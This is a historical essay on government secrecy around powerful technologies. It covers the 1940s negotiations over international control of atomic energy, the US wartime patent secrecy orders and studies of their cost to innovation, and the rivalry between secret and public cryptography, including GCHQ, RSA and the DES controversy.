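Hardly anyone else in Washington knew of these promises. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the first attempts to govern atomic energy, Truman had not heard of an important wartime agreement on cooperation when he became president, and he ignored it when he found out. In November 1945 he signed a short new memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, that called for "full and effective cooperation". Attlee thought this included help with building reactors. Truman replied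 that it covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise. Attlee urged King to take a strong position on what the words meant, but King declined, according to correspondence in the State Department files.

The American and British leaders made their original atomic agreement in secret, and their successors found it very hard to renew openly. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum Arneson wrote as the State Department's atomic energy adviser, describes two American worries. One was that Britain would be badly exposed in another war and was therefore a poor place for plutonium reactors. The other was that the United Nations Charter required members to register their treaties, and American officials feared that a new agreement with Britain, once public, would damage the UN talks on international control.

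The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, barred the US government from sharing most atomic information with any other country. In February, while the bill was before Congress, the press had reported on a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, which hurt Britain's case. Most members of Congress had never heard of the Quebec Agreement and did not know what the President had promised in it. Britain published the agreement only in 1954, as the treaty record in the UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) shows. Churchill later said McMahon had told him that the Act would not have passed if Congress had known of the agreement, though McMahon may have said this out of politeness.

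In January 1947 a handful of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. British plans were older than the McMahon Act, so the decision was not simply a result of it. According to Arneson, the British had decided on their own production programme soon after the war, and they announced large plutonium reactors, for research and possible military use, while the talks on sharing were still going on. The Act meant that Britain could not rely on American help, which probably made its bomb slower and more expensive to build, but British scientists could still use what they had already learned. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested its bomb in October 1952.

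Britain also had uranium ore to withhold. Under a temporary arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new ore equally. Britain accumulated far more than it could use, while the American programme ran short. In November 1947 the United States decided to reopen negotiations, largely to get this ore. In January 1948 the two governments dropped the Quebec terms, including Britain's right to be asked before America used the bomb. The United States obtained most of the ore, and Britain obtained exchanges in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. The bargain largely fit Attlee's complaint of 1946 that the Americans cooperated readily where they gained and much less readily where Britain did.

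### Bohr's proposal and Truman's remark

The Quebec Agreement barred Churchill and Roosevelt from telling the Soviet Union about the bomb without each other's consent, so Niels Bohr had to persuade both. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and proposed that the United States inform Moscow of the project and open talks on international control. In his memorandum for Roosevelt, he called for a complete exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security", but did not explain who would inspect what, or what would happen to existing plants and weapons. His argument depended on timing, because the Soviets might take the news as a sign of good faith if the Americans told them before they had a bomb, but would probably take it as a threat after the Americans had destroyed a city.

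Churchill wrote that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Roosevelt disliked contradicting people to their faces, so Bohr left their meeting believing he had made an impression. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Bohr had mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether he was a security risk. In September, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park to keep the bomb in the "utmost secrecy".

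That same month Vannevar Bush and his colleague James Conant gave the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, advice much closer to Bohr's. They warned that other countries could catch up within four years and that excessive secrecy could lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union. They wanted to share the science with all countries and hold back only manufacturing and military details.

By then the Soviet government had known about the Anglo-American programme for over two years through its spies. In February 1945 one of them, probably the British diplomat Donald Maclean, reported that the United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium. As Ord points out, this gave Stalin evidence that his allies were acting against him. Soviet officials had also openly requested reactor materials under Lend-Lease, the American wartime aid programme. The Americans agreed to send a kilogram of purified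 uranium but deliberately sent impure metal, probably because refusing would have shown that the material mattered.

Truman met Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945, days after the first atomic test. After one session he casually mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, without saying that it was atomic. Stalin replied that he hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan. Truman may have thought that he had met the obligation to inform an ally while giving nothing away. Stalin already knew about the bomb, so he could learn from the remark only how little Truman was prepared to say. Stalin had not been a trusting partner before then, since his agents had been stealing American documents throughout the war.

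### Who would disclose first

After Hiroshima everyone knew that the bomb existed, but the United States and the Soviet Union still had secrets to bargain with. The Soviet Union did not know how many bombs the United States had, and the United States knew very little about Soviet reactors or uranium. Any agreement to control the bomb had to settle what each country would reveal and in what order.

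In March 1946 a group of consultants whose leading physicist was Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for the State Department. They thought that inspectors alone could never police national atomic industries. They proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium mines and all plants with military uses, and would spread its plants among countries so that no state could gain much by seizing those on its soil. Inspectors would also have had an easier job, because any national uranium mine would have been a violation, whatever its purpose.

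Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the American proposal at the UN, made it tougher. He wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start, no Security Council veto on atomic matters and swift punishment for violators. He presented the plan on 14 June 1946, and five days later Andrei Gromyko answered with a Soviet plan to ban and destroy atomic weapons before setting up inspections.

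| Plan | What the Soviet Union would reveal or give up | What the United States would reveal or give up | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal | Information on its facilities, then its mines and dangerous plants | The same, and its bombs | Both sides disclose in stages; American bombs go last, with no date for ending production |
| Baruch | A survey of its resources and its veto on atomic matters, then control of dangerous activities | Information and facilities in later stages, then its bombs | The Soviet survey comes first and the American bombs come last |
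| Gromyko | The right to build bombs; information through a UN committee | All its bombs, within three months of the treaty taking effect; information through the same committee | The ban and American disarmament come first; a second committee checks compliance, subject to the veto |

Under Baruch's terms, the United States could have stopped after the survey, knowing where the Soviet Union's uranium was and still holding its own bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its technical progress and of its ore, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. His objection was strong. Stalin's government had reason to fear that a survey would show American bombers where to go, since several American generals wanted to use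 force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

Gromyko's terms were just as one-sided. The United States would have had to destroy its whole arsenal and then rely on a committee under the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, for proof of Soviet compliance. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet delegates argued that no negotiation could be fair while the Americans could use their monopoly to coerce others. American officials believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe, and they would not give up the bomb without controls. They disagreed among themselves about the veto, but OSTI reports that they never considered concessions on the stages.

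The trade-off between transparency and security was severe. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without appearing to threaten the Soviet Union's survival. The Soviet position did shift slightly. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to Moscow, warned that the position looked weak because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The historian David Holloway, who describes these exchanges in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, doesn't take them as proof that Stalin wanted an agreement. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its atomic monopoly, and offering a reasonable-looking alternative served that purpose.

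The UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from taking effect.

### Whose advice the Americans heard

Zaidi and Dafoe find that secrecy badly damaged American deliberation, mainly because it gave so much power to Leslie Groves. He controlled access to the information and could win an argument by pointing out how little his opponents knew. From November 1945 he usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. His confidence depended partly on a secret effort to corner the world's good uranium, but he did not cite that effort as a reason, so outsiders could not challenge it. Bush, Conant and Leo Szilard had thought that the Soviets could find enough ore, but in late 1944 and early 1945 the project's security rules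 stifled their objections. Truman's belief in a long monopoly came directly from Groves, and it gave him less reason to bargain the monopoly away.

The armed forces also lacked basic facts. In January 1946 military planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed they would need 196 bombs, including reserves. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how small the stockpile was. Secrecy usefully hid this embarrassing weakness from Moscow, but also from most of the American officials who were deciding how much the monopoly was worth.

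Few people outside the project understood enough physics to help design a system of control. Most of those working on the Acheson-Lilienthal plan knew almost nothing about atomic energy, and Oppenheimer had to teach them before he could draft it. The group placed great hope in "denaturing", or mixing another isotope into reactor fuel so that it could not explode, though they admitted that this was not foolproof. Soon after the plan became public, other scientists and Groves attacked the idea as impractical. The episode fits Kantrowitz's argument about secrecy and error, since open criticism quickly exposed a weakness that a small group had accepted.

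Secrecy was only one of several problems, however. Vanity and party politics also shaped the American proposals. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress liked him, and Baruch chose advisers from among friends who knew little about atomic matters. Openness would not always have helped diplomacy either. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the atomic "secret", although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that leaders sometimes need private talks, as Nixon did with China, to make offers that a hawkish public would punish.

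### Did secrecy cause the arms race?

Western leaders hid the atomic bomb from Stalin, their ally, but he found out about it and responded to Hiroshima with a crash programme to build his own. This sequence gives some support to the view that secrecy contributed to the arms race. Because Stalin already knew about the bomb, secrecy could have contributed only by confirming his suspicions about what his allies intended. He had plenty of other reasons for suspicion, such as the disputes over Poland and Germany, and nobody can separate their effects.

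Gromyko shared the usual view that Stalin would have built a bomb whatever the Americans told him, but his account gives it only limited support. In a passage quoted by the Wilson Center, he wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin well understood Truman would not give up his. Stalin's attitude to a government that meant to keep its weapons is little evidence of how he would have treated an early offer to give them up.

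Stalin's conduct is better evidence for the reply. He revived atomic research in 1942, while still allied with the United States, although the programme stayed small until 1945. He opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, treated scientific exchange as a way of extracting American knowledge, and apparently did not fear an arms race. The British case also counts against the simplest form of Bohr's argument, because it shows that telling a state about a weapon does not remove its reasons for wanting one. British scientists had worked on the project and knew much of what there was to know, but their government still wanted its own bomb.

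Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that international control failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough, and that better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved it. Circumstances would have had to be radically different. For example, the Soviet Union might have agreed if it had been content with junior status, or if Stalin had died in 1945 and a more accommodating leader had replaced him. This conclusion seems right for the negotiations of 1946, but it is less informative about 1944. Nobody made Stalin the offer Bohr wanted, so no document can show how he would have answered. The cables Holloway discusses date from after Hiroshima, when Stalin had already committed himself to the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe also admit that historians know much less about the Soviet side than about the American side.

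Bohr's offer would have given away less than Churchill feared, because Soviet spies were already supplying many of the details. Soviet openness might have been more dangerous. American planners had great difficulty finding atomic targets in the Soviet Union, and Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible information about Soviet progress could have triggered a war. Soviet secrecy may therefore have helped prevent an attack while only the United States had the bomb.

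The evidence that secrecy affected the pace of the arms race is stronger. Many American policymakers were so sure of their lead that they opposed even a programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American military and intelligence planners and pushed the United States towards the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work on it in January 1950, five months after the test. A government that had expected the Soviet bomb might well have made the same choice, but it could have spent years considering it.

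## Secret patents in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office put about 11,200 patent applications under secrecy orders. It lifted nearly all the orders still in force on one day in November 1945. This programme comes closer to an experiment than the atomic cases, which cannot show how much harm invention secrecy usually does because there was no open Manhattan Project to compare with the secret one. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the mass release to estimate how compulsory secrecy affected the firms involved and later inventions.

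### How the government made an order

Congress passed the wartime law on 1 July 1940, shortly after the fall of France, and modelled it on a statute from the First World War. The law allowed the Commissioner of Patents to withhold a patent and keep the invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence.

An examiner who specialised in the subject read each application first. If he thought it bore on national defence, he sent it to a new office, later called the War Division. Technical staff from four agencies reviewed it there: the War Department, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War, and the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which Vannevar Bush directed. As soon as one of them recommended secrecy, the Patent Office suspended the application and sent the applicant a standard letter.

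The letter forbade the applicant to disclose the invention without permission and offered no means of appeal. At first, an inventor who disobeyed could lose the patent. From August 1941 he also risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and he needed permission to file any American invention abroad. He could offer the invention to the government and seek compensation for its use, but only once he had his patent. National Cash Register stood to lose its British rights unless it pursued an application that the American order forbade.

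Lifting a secrecy order was harder than making one because all four agencies had to agree, which took two to six months. Paul Stoutenburgh wrote to Bush in April 1945 that there was a "natural tendency" to play it safe and leave the order in place. Officials had reason to be cautious, because they could be blamed for a leak, while hardly anyone would notice if an invention failed to spread.

About one in 25 patents filed during the war received a secrecy order, and the share was much higher in some fields. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, the government temporarily kept secret 45% of those on cryptography and 38% of those on radar. In synthetic resins and rubber, which had large civilian markets, the share reached 62% in the peak year.

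On 30 August 1945 a new Commissioner met the agencies to plan the release of secret inventions. The War Department wanted to keep some of them secret, so the agencies got 90 days to list their exceptions, and all other secrecy orders ended on 30 November. Fewer than 800 orders remained at the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy. Officials at the meeting already doubted that the policy would suit peacetime, because they feared it would lead inventors to hide their work and would slow technical progress.

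### How Gross measured the effects

Gross first searched the archives of three wartime agencies to find out which applications had been secret. He identified 8,475, about three-quarters of the total, and 6,353 of these had become patents by 1979. The missing ones probably do little harm to the study, because the secret patents that ended up in his comparison group would make the effects of secrecy look smaller than they were. He also found roughly 19,000 applications that officials had reviewed and decided not to keep secret.

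He measured later invention mainly by citations. Patent examiners check whether an invention is new by looking for similar earlier patents, and since 1947 American patents have listed the ones they used. If few later patents cite an invention, few people have patented anything close to it. Examiners supplied nearly all the citations in this period, so a citation shows that two inventions were similar but not that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

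Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison with open patents could wrongly suggest that secrecy was good for an invention. Secret patents eventually received about 2.5 more citations than the typical patent of the same class and year, where the average was 4.6.

The mass release offers a way around this problem because it made the length of secrecy depend largely on the filing date, and much less on how dangerous officials thought the invention was. An inventor who applied in 1940 could wait five years for the order to end, while one who applied in early 1945 waited only months. For each filing year, Gross measured the gap in later citations between secret and open patents in the same technical class, then checked whether it changed between 1940 and 1945. If long secrecy did harm, the secret patents of 1940 should have done worse, relative to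 open patents from the same year, than those of 1945.

The method would fail if officials had become more selective during the war, because the later secret patents would have been better to begin with. If anything, the evidence suggests officials became less selective, since they kept about 25% of the applications they reviewed secret in 1941 and about 40% in 1945.

Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents. Most of them stayed secret for a decade or more regardless of filing date, so the mass release cannot be used to study them. The exclusion was sensible, but the results therefore do not cover the most closely guarded technology of the war.

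### Fewer later inventions, for some firms

Across all secret patents, Gross found no statistically clear effect on whether anyone later cited them. A difference appeared only when he separated firms that had research contracts with Bush's office from those that did not. Among firms without contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940, after he adjusted for the corresponding difference among open patents. Because most patents are eventually cited, this is an increase of roughly 15%. The estimates for 1941 to 1944 mostly rise with the filing date, as expected if longer secrecy does more harm, but only the 1943 estimate is statistically clear.

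Several checks support this result. Applications that officials had reviewed and cleared showed no such pattern, so the review did not cause it. Secrecy also had no effect on how often a firm's later patents cited its own earlier ones, which makes sense because a firm could still build on what it already knew. The gap was concentrated in patents filed three or four years later and then faded, which suggests that secrecy reduced related inventions for a few years but did not suppress the ideas permanently.

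Contractors may have escaped the effect because they could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. They held between 60% and 80% of the secret patents, so the citation evidence of harm comes from the minority of secret inventions whose owners had no government research programme in which to discuss them.

### Firms that left the field

Gross compared firms' patenting before and after the war to see what they did after a secrecy order. His sample was owners of pre-war patents who had received at least one order. For each owner and field, he calculated the share of wartime applications that the government had made secret. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points relative to the early 1930s, in the chance of filing any patent in that field as this share rises from 0 to 100%.

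| Patent owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Without wartime research contracts | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| With wartime research contracts | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |

These effects were large and lasted for 15 years after nearly all the orders had ended. Some firms stopped patenting altogether for a time. Gross suggests that firms that had moved their research elsewhere found it expensive to move back because they had built up different skills and equipment. Firms may also have stayed away because Congress made the secrecy powers permanent in the early 1950s.

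However, the figures for small firms may be too high. A firm enters the comparison only if it received a secrecy order in the field, so a firm that filed only one wartime application in that field automatically scores 100%. Such firms may already have been losing interest in the field, although the heavily affected ones showed no statistically clear decline before the war.

Patents are also only a partial measure of knowledge. A firm that expected another secrecy order could have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks this is not the main explanation, because large firms are usually the ones that switch between patents and trade secrets, and here small firms reacted most. His inference is reasonable, but he could not observe inventions that nobody tried to patent.

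There is also some evidence that secrecy kept inventions off the market. Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, received more secrecy orders than any other chemical firm and regularly published a catalogue of its products. Gross searched five editions for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The terms came from the whole industry's patents, so Du Pont may have held back its own products or been unable to license other firms' inventions. Customers may still have been able to buy another product that served the same purpose.

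### The policy kept new terms out of print

The government had accepted these drawbacks to keep technology from the enemy, and published writing suggests that the policy worked. Gross took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. He then tracked how often each one occurred between 1935 and 1955 in the full text of patents that were never secret and in Google's collection of scanned books. He needed to search the books too because a leak could have reached a textbook or trade manual without reaching another patent.

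In both searches, writers used terms from secret patents no more than those from open ones until 1945, even though the secret inventions were on average more important and should have attracted more discussion. From 1945 the use of terms from secret patents jumped, and it stayed higher for at least ten years. In the books, there was no such jump for terms from applications that officials had reviewed and let through. So people wanted to write about the things that the secret patents' terms described, but hardly anyone did for most of the war.

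Secrecy orders probably do not explain the whole effect. The government also classified its own research, and Gross presents the orders as one part of a wider system. The jump begins in 1945, but most orders ran until the end of that November, so the relaxation of other controls may have contributed. The test also covers only published books, so it would not have detected that Soviet agents had obtained the bomb's design from people inside the project.

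The benefits of secrecy are harder to estimate. They depend on what Germany or Japan would have done with an American patent on radar or synthetic rubber, which the study does not try to establish. Secrecy could have helped a great deal in a few cases and hardly at all in thousands of others. Some of the harms would probably have arisen under any form of the policy, but officials could have avoided others by reviewing the secrecy orders more often.

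The total harm to innovation is also uncertain. The patent classes with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests that secrecy did not severely harm them, but no comparable set of fields shows how fast they would have grown without it. The results are also difficult to apply to an ordinary economy, where the same orders might do more harm. Patent applications fell by almost half by 1943 as industry turned to production, so many inventors had little time to build on each other's work anyway.

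### The 1951 Act and science cut off by war

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, secrecy orders became much rarer. The Patent Office issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, or about one for every 5,000 of the 5.8 million applications. But orders accumulate because they can be renewed, and the Federation of American Scientists counted 6,471 in force at the end of fiscal 2024, many of them probably decades old. In 2012, after the House of Representatives raised the idea, the Patent Office asked for comments on extending the orders to inventions that matter for "economic security". Business and legal groups objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information and drive research away from the patent system.

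Evidence from the peacetime law suggests a larger loss than the wartime study does. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) examines secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the study counts citations to the earlier patents on which the secret ones built. It compares these with similar patents that had led to open inventions and had been cited equally often up to that point. When the secrecy lasted more than three years, the earlier patents received about 41% fewer new citations while the order was in force, and 45% fewer if the count continued for five years after publication. An alternative statistical model gives 29% and 33%. Orders of less than a year had no clear effect, as one would expect, because the patent office then published nothing before it granted a patent, and examination took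 at least that long anyway. The loss was clear only among inventors more than 500 kilometres away, who probably depended more on written information than neighbours did. The study can include only orders that the government later lifted, so it does not measure the effect of the thousands still in force.

Scientists can also lose access to knowledge without any secrecy order. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studied the First World War, which delayed foreign journals and stopped most conferences between the Allied countries and the Central Powers, led by Germany. Allied scientists then boycotted their former enemies for years after the war. The share of citations that went to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. Citations to the enemy's pre-war work did not fall in the same way, so scientists were probably missing the new papers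 rather than refusing to cite them. American biochemists, who had relied on leading research from the other camp, published about 30% less than American biologists, who had relied on work at home. War and a boycott caused this loss, so the figure does not measure the effect of a secrecy law, but it does show what can happen to experts who are cut off from the best work in their field. The most productive scientists lost five to 15 times as much output as the others, partly because they had more to lose. A secret programme that isolates its staff may therefore do the most damage to the people it most wanted to recruit.

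## Secret and public cryptography

Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, was among the subjects with the most secret patents in the Second World War. The American government had a near-monopoly on the subject from the early 1950s until about 1970, according to a formerly classified 1981 history from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. From about 1970, banks and computer companies began to need encryption too, and university researchers began to design it.

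Cryptography is closer to AI than the atomic bomb is in that its products are mostly ideas and software, which need no uranium and cost almost nothing to copy. A civilian research field also developed alongside the secret one, and the two covered some of the same problems, so historians can compare what each side discovered and when.

### Encryption without a shared secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first needed to share a secret key, which somebody had to deliver safely. Armies used couriers and found this difficult. It was almost impossible for a bank and a customer who had never met.

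Public-key cryptography removes the need for a shared secret. The recipient creates two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The method relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover sufficiently large primes from their product.

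In the best-known version, RSA, the recipient picks primes P and Q and publishes their product N together with a number e. The recipient keeps a third number, d, chosen so that d × e leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (P − 1)(Q − 1). The sender raises the message M to the power e, divides by N and sends the remainder, C. The recipient raises C to the power d and divides by N, and the remainder is M. For example, if the primes are 3 and 11, N is 33, and e can be 3 and d can be 7. To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient calculates 31⁷ and divides by 33, which leaves 4. An eavesdropper could easily factor 33, but real keys use primes with hundreds of digits.

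### GCHQ and the universities

James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had assumed like everyone else that secure communication required a shared secret. He changed his mind when he read a wartime Bell Telephone company report by an unknown author. The report described how the person receiving a call could add noise to the line and then subtract it, which no one else could do. Ellis explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that this worked because the recipient took part in the encryption. He asked himself in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and proved within minutes that it could in principle. His proof, which he wrote up for colleagues in January 1970, used lookup tables far too large to build.

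Ellis was weak in number theory and left the practical methods to others. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks found one that is essentially RSA, with e set equal to N. Malcolm Williamson proposed a different method two months later and afterwards simplified it. In the simpler version, two people openly agree on a number x and a large number q. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when xᵃ is divided by q. The other picks a secret number b and sends the remainder for xᵇ. Each raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number and divides by q again. Both get the same remainder, that for xᵃᵇ, which they can use as a key. An eavesdropper sees both messages but cannot easily work out a or b.

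Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University, who did not know about the secret work, published the general idea of public-key cryptography and the same key exchange in 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed with RSA.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | Secret lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About six years |
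| A method based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | Just over three years |
| Key exchange | Williamson, written up in August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Three months between the papers, though Williamson had the idea earlier |

GCHQ's lead was short, and it ended without espionage or a leak. The mathematics was available to anyone, and the growth of computer networks had given civilians a reason to work on the problem. University researchers also found things that GCHQ had not. Diffie and Hellman described digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. Ellis does not mention signatures in his account, and he acknowledges that his colleagues had not anticipated one family of public methods, although it turned out to be weak.

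GCHQ disclosed its work only in December 1997. Ellis had died a few days earlier, according to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), so he never received public credit. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted GCHQ had invented the idea in parallel.

### Who put it to use

Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* reports that GCHQ was unsure the method was foolproof and hesitated to use it. The worry was reasonable because very few people had been allowed to look for a flaw. Ellis declined to discuss specific applications, so GCHQ may have used the method more than outsiders know.

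The NSA's objections are better documented. According to the 1981 NSA history, written four years after RSA became public, keys would have to be about 1,000 bits long, and a single transmission error would make a message unreadable. An impostor could also supply a false public key and read the replies. The NSA was "not yet prepared to accept PKC as a wave of the future", though it saw a possible use in delivering conventional keys to small groups. These were real difficulties, but the NSA had less need to solve them because it already had a large organisation that made and delivered keys.

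Companies and strangers on a network had no such organisation. MIT received 7,000 requests for the report on RSA, and by 2014 the system protected most encrypted internet traffic, according to an article in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). According to another internal NSA history, RSA was later adopted for exchanging keys in the STU-III, a secure telephone for government users. The secret agencies had been slow to develop the idea, and they eventually benefited from public researchers' work to improve and test it.

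### A sound cipher under suspicion

Secret research was much further ahead of public research in codebreaking. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which set technical standards for the American government, asked companies for a cipher to protect unclassified computer data. IBM was already working on one to secure cash machines. The NSA gave the head of IBM's team a security clearance and worked with him on the design, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

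DES encrypts a message in blocks of 64 bits (ones and zeros) and mixes each block with a 56-bit key over 16 rounds. In every round, part of the block passes through eight small lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. Without well-designed S-boxes, the cipher would reduce to equations that are easy to solve.

IBM's designers knew by 1974 about a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The cipher mixes both messages with the same key, so the key cancels out of the difference between them at the input to an S-box. A badly designed S-box turns that difference into one particular output difference far more often than it should. The attacker can then predict how the difference will change from round to round. When a pair of encrypted messages matches the prediction,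 the attacker can deduce part of the key.

IBM therefore chose S-boxes with no strong patterns of this kind. Any given input difference can come from 32 pairs of inputs, and IBM allowed no more than eight of them to produce the same output difference. Other rules forced a difference to spread through many S-boxes, so that a long prediction would rarely be correct. Coppersmith (1994), who had helped write these rules, explained them twenty years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who later discovered the attack independently, estimated that it would need about 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted on the target's own machine, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

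After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the rules to itself because they would have revealed the attack. University researchers published the attack in 1990, so the secret lasted about 16 years. The secrecy probably helped American codebreakers. One of the first public uses of the attack was against a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, whose designers would surely have built it differently had they known about the attack. But American companies that designed their own ciphers didn't know about it either.

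The silence also made people suspicious of DES. Participants at a 1977 workshop agreed that DES was sound but complained that they could not fully assess it, because IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had asked it not to. Critics suspected a "trap door", a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found that the NSA had not tampered with the design, though it had indirectly helped with the S-boxes. The full study was classified, so people who distrusted the secret design process were being asked to trust a secret investigation. Congress had also recently investigated the intelligence agencies for spying on Americans, which made the NSA harder to trust.

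The critics were wrong about the S-boxes, but they had good reason to worry about the key. An attacker can always try every possible key, and each bit removed halves the work. According to the Senate summary, the NSA convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. But declassified documents cited by Corrigan-Gibbs show that the NSA pressed for 48 bits instead of 64, and the two sides compromised on 56. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, said in 1979 that the charge of weakening the standard was "totally false". He later acknowledged that the NSA wanted encryption strong enough to stop business competitors but not a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort.

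The length of the DES key was public, so outsiders could use calculations to argue about whether it was long enough. At a workshop in 1976, most participants thought that a special machine costing $10 to $12 million would need between six months and ten years to try every key. One scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. By then DES had been in use for two decades, though most of the scientists consulted by the Senate had been willing to vouch for it for only five to ten years.

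The NSA could not easily have reassured people about its abilities. The 1981 NSA history denies that the agency was breaking DES, but its answer to whether the agency could is "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you." Answering "no" would have shown foreign governments an upper limit on the agency's abilities, and "yes" a lower limit.

Despite the suspicion, DES had become the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world by the early 1990s. When the NSA offered a more sophisticated replacement in 1987, banks were so committed to DES that they asked to keep it. The suspicion mainly damaged trust in the NSA, and that damage lasted after the technical question was settled. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether an unexplained change to a cipher strengthens or sabotages it. Some of the later suspicion was better founded. In 2007 researchers showed that a random-number generator the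 NSA had promoted as a standard could contain a hidden key for whoever had chosen its constants. After leaks in 2013 strengthened the suspicion, the standards agency withdrew the generator.

### Attempts to restrain the researchers

The NSA had serious reasons to worry about public research. Foreign governments might learn from it that their codes were weak and replace them. A published discovery could also endanger American code equipment, which was expensive to replace and stayed in service for decades. Some machines in use around 1980 dated from soon after the Second World War. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, adds the opposing concern that businesses needed strong encryption against fraud and foreign sabotage, so too much secrecy could harm national security.

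In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, warned an engineers' association that papers at its coming conference might break the law on arms exports. Hellman and two of his students were due to speak. A Stanford lawyer thought publication was legal, but told Hellman that if he lost in court, the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Hellman presented the students' work himself because the university could more easily defend a professor. Nobody was prosecuted. The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted alone. It also found that vague rules were creating uncertainty that was bad for research, even without deliberate harassment.

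In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida had invented there. Six months later the Patent Office sent him a secrecy order, even though the government had helped pay for the research. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed the principles of his invention. The university protested, newspapers took up the story, and the Patent Office cancelled the order in June 1978. Bremer (1978) wrote in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, apparently about the same case, that university administrators had got the order lifted without using the formal procedure for challenging it. An inventor without an institution's support might have waited much longer.

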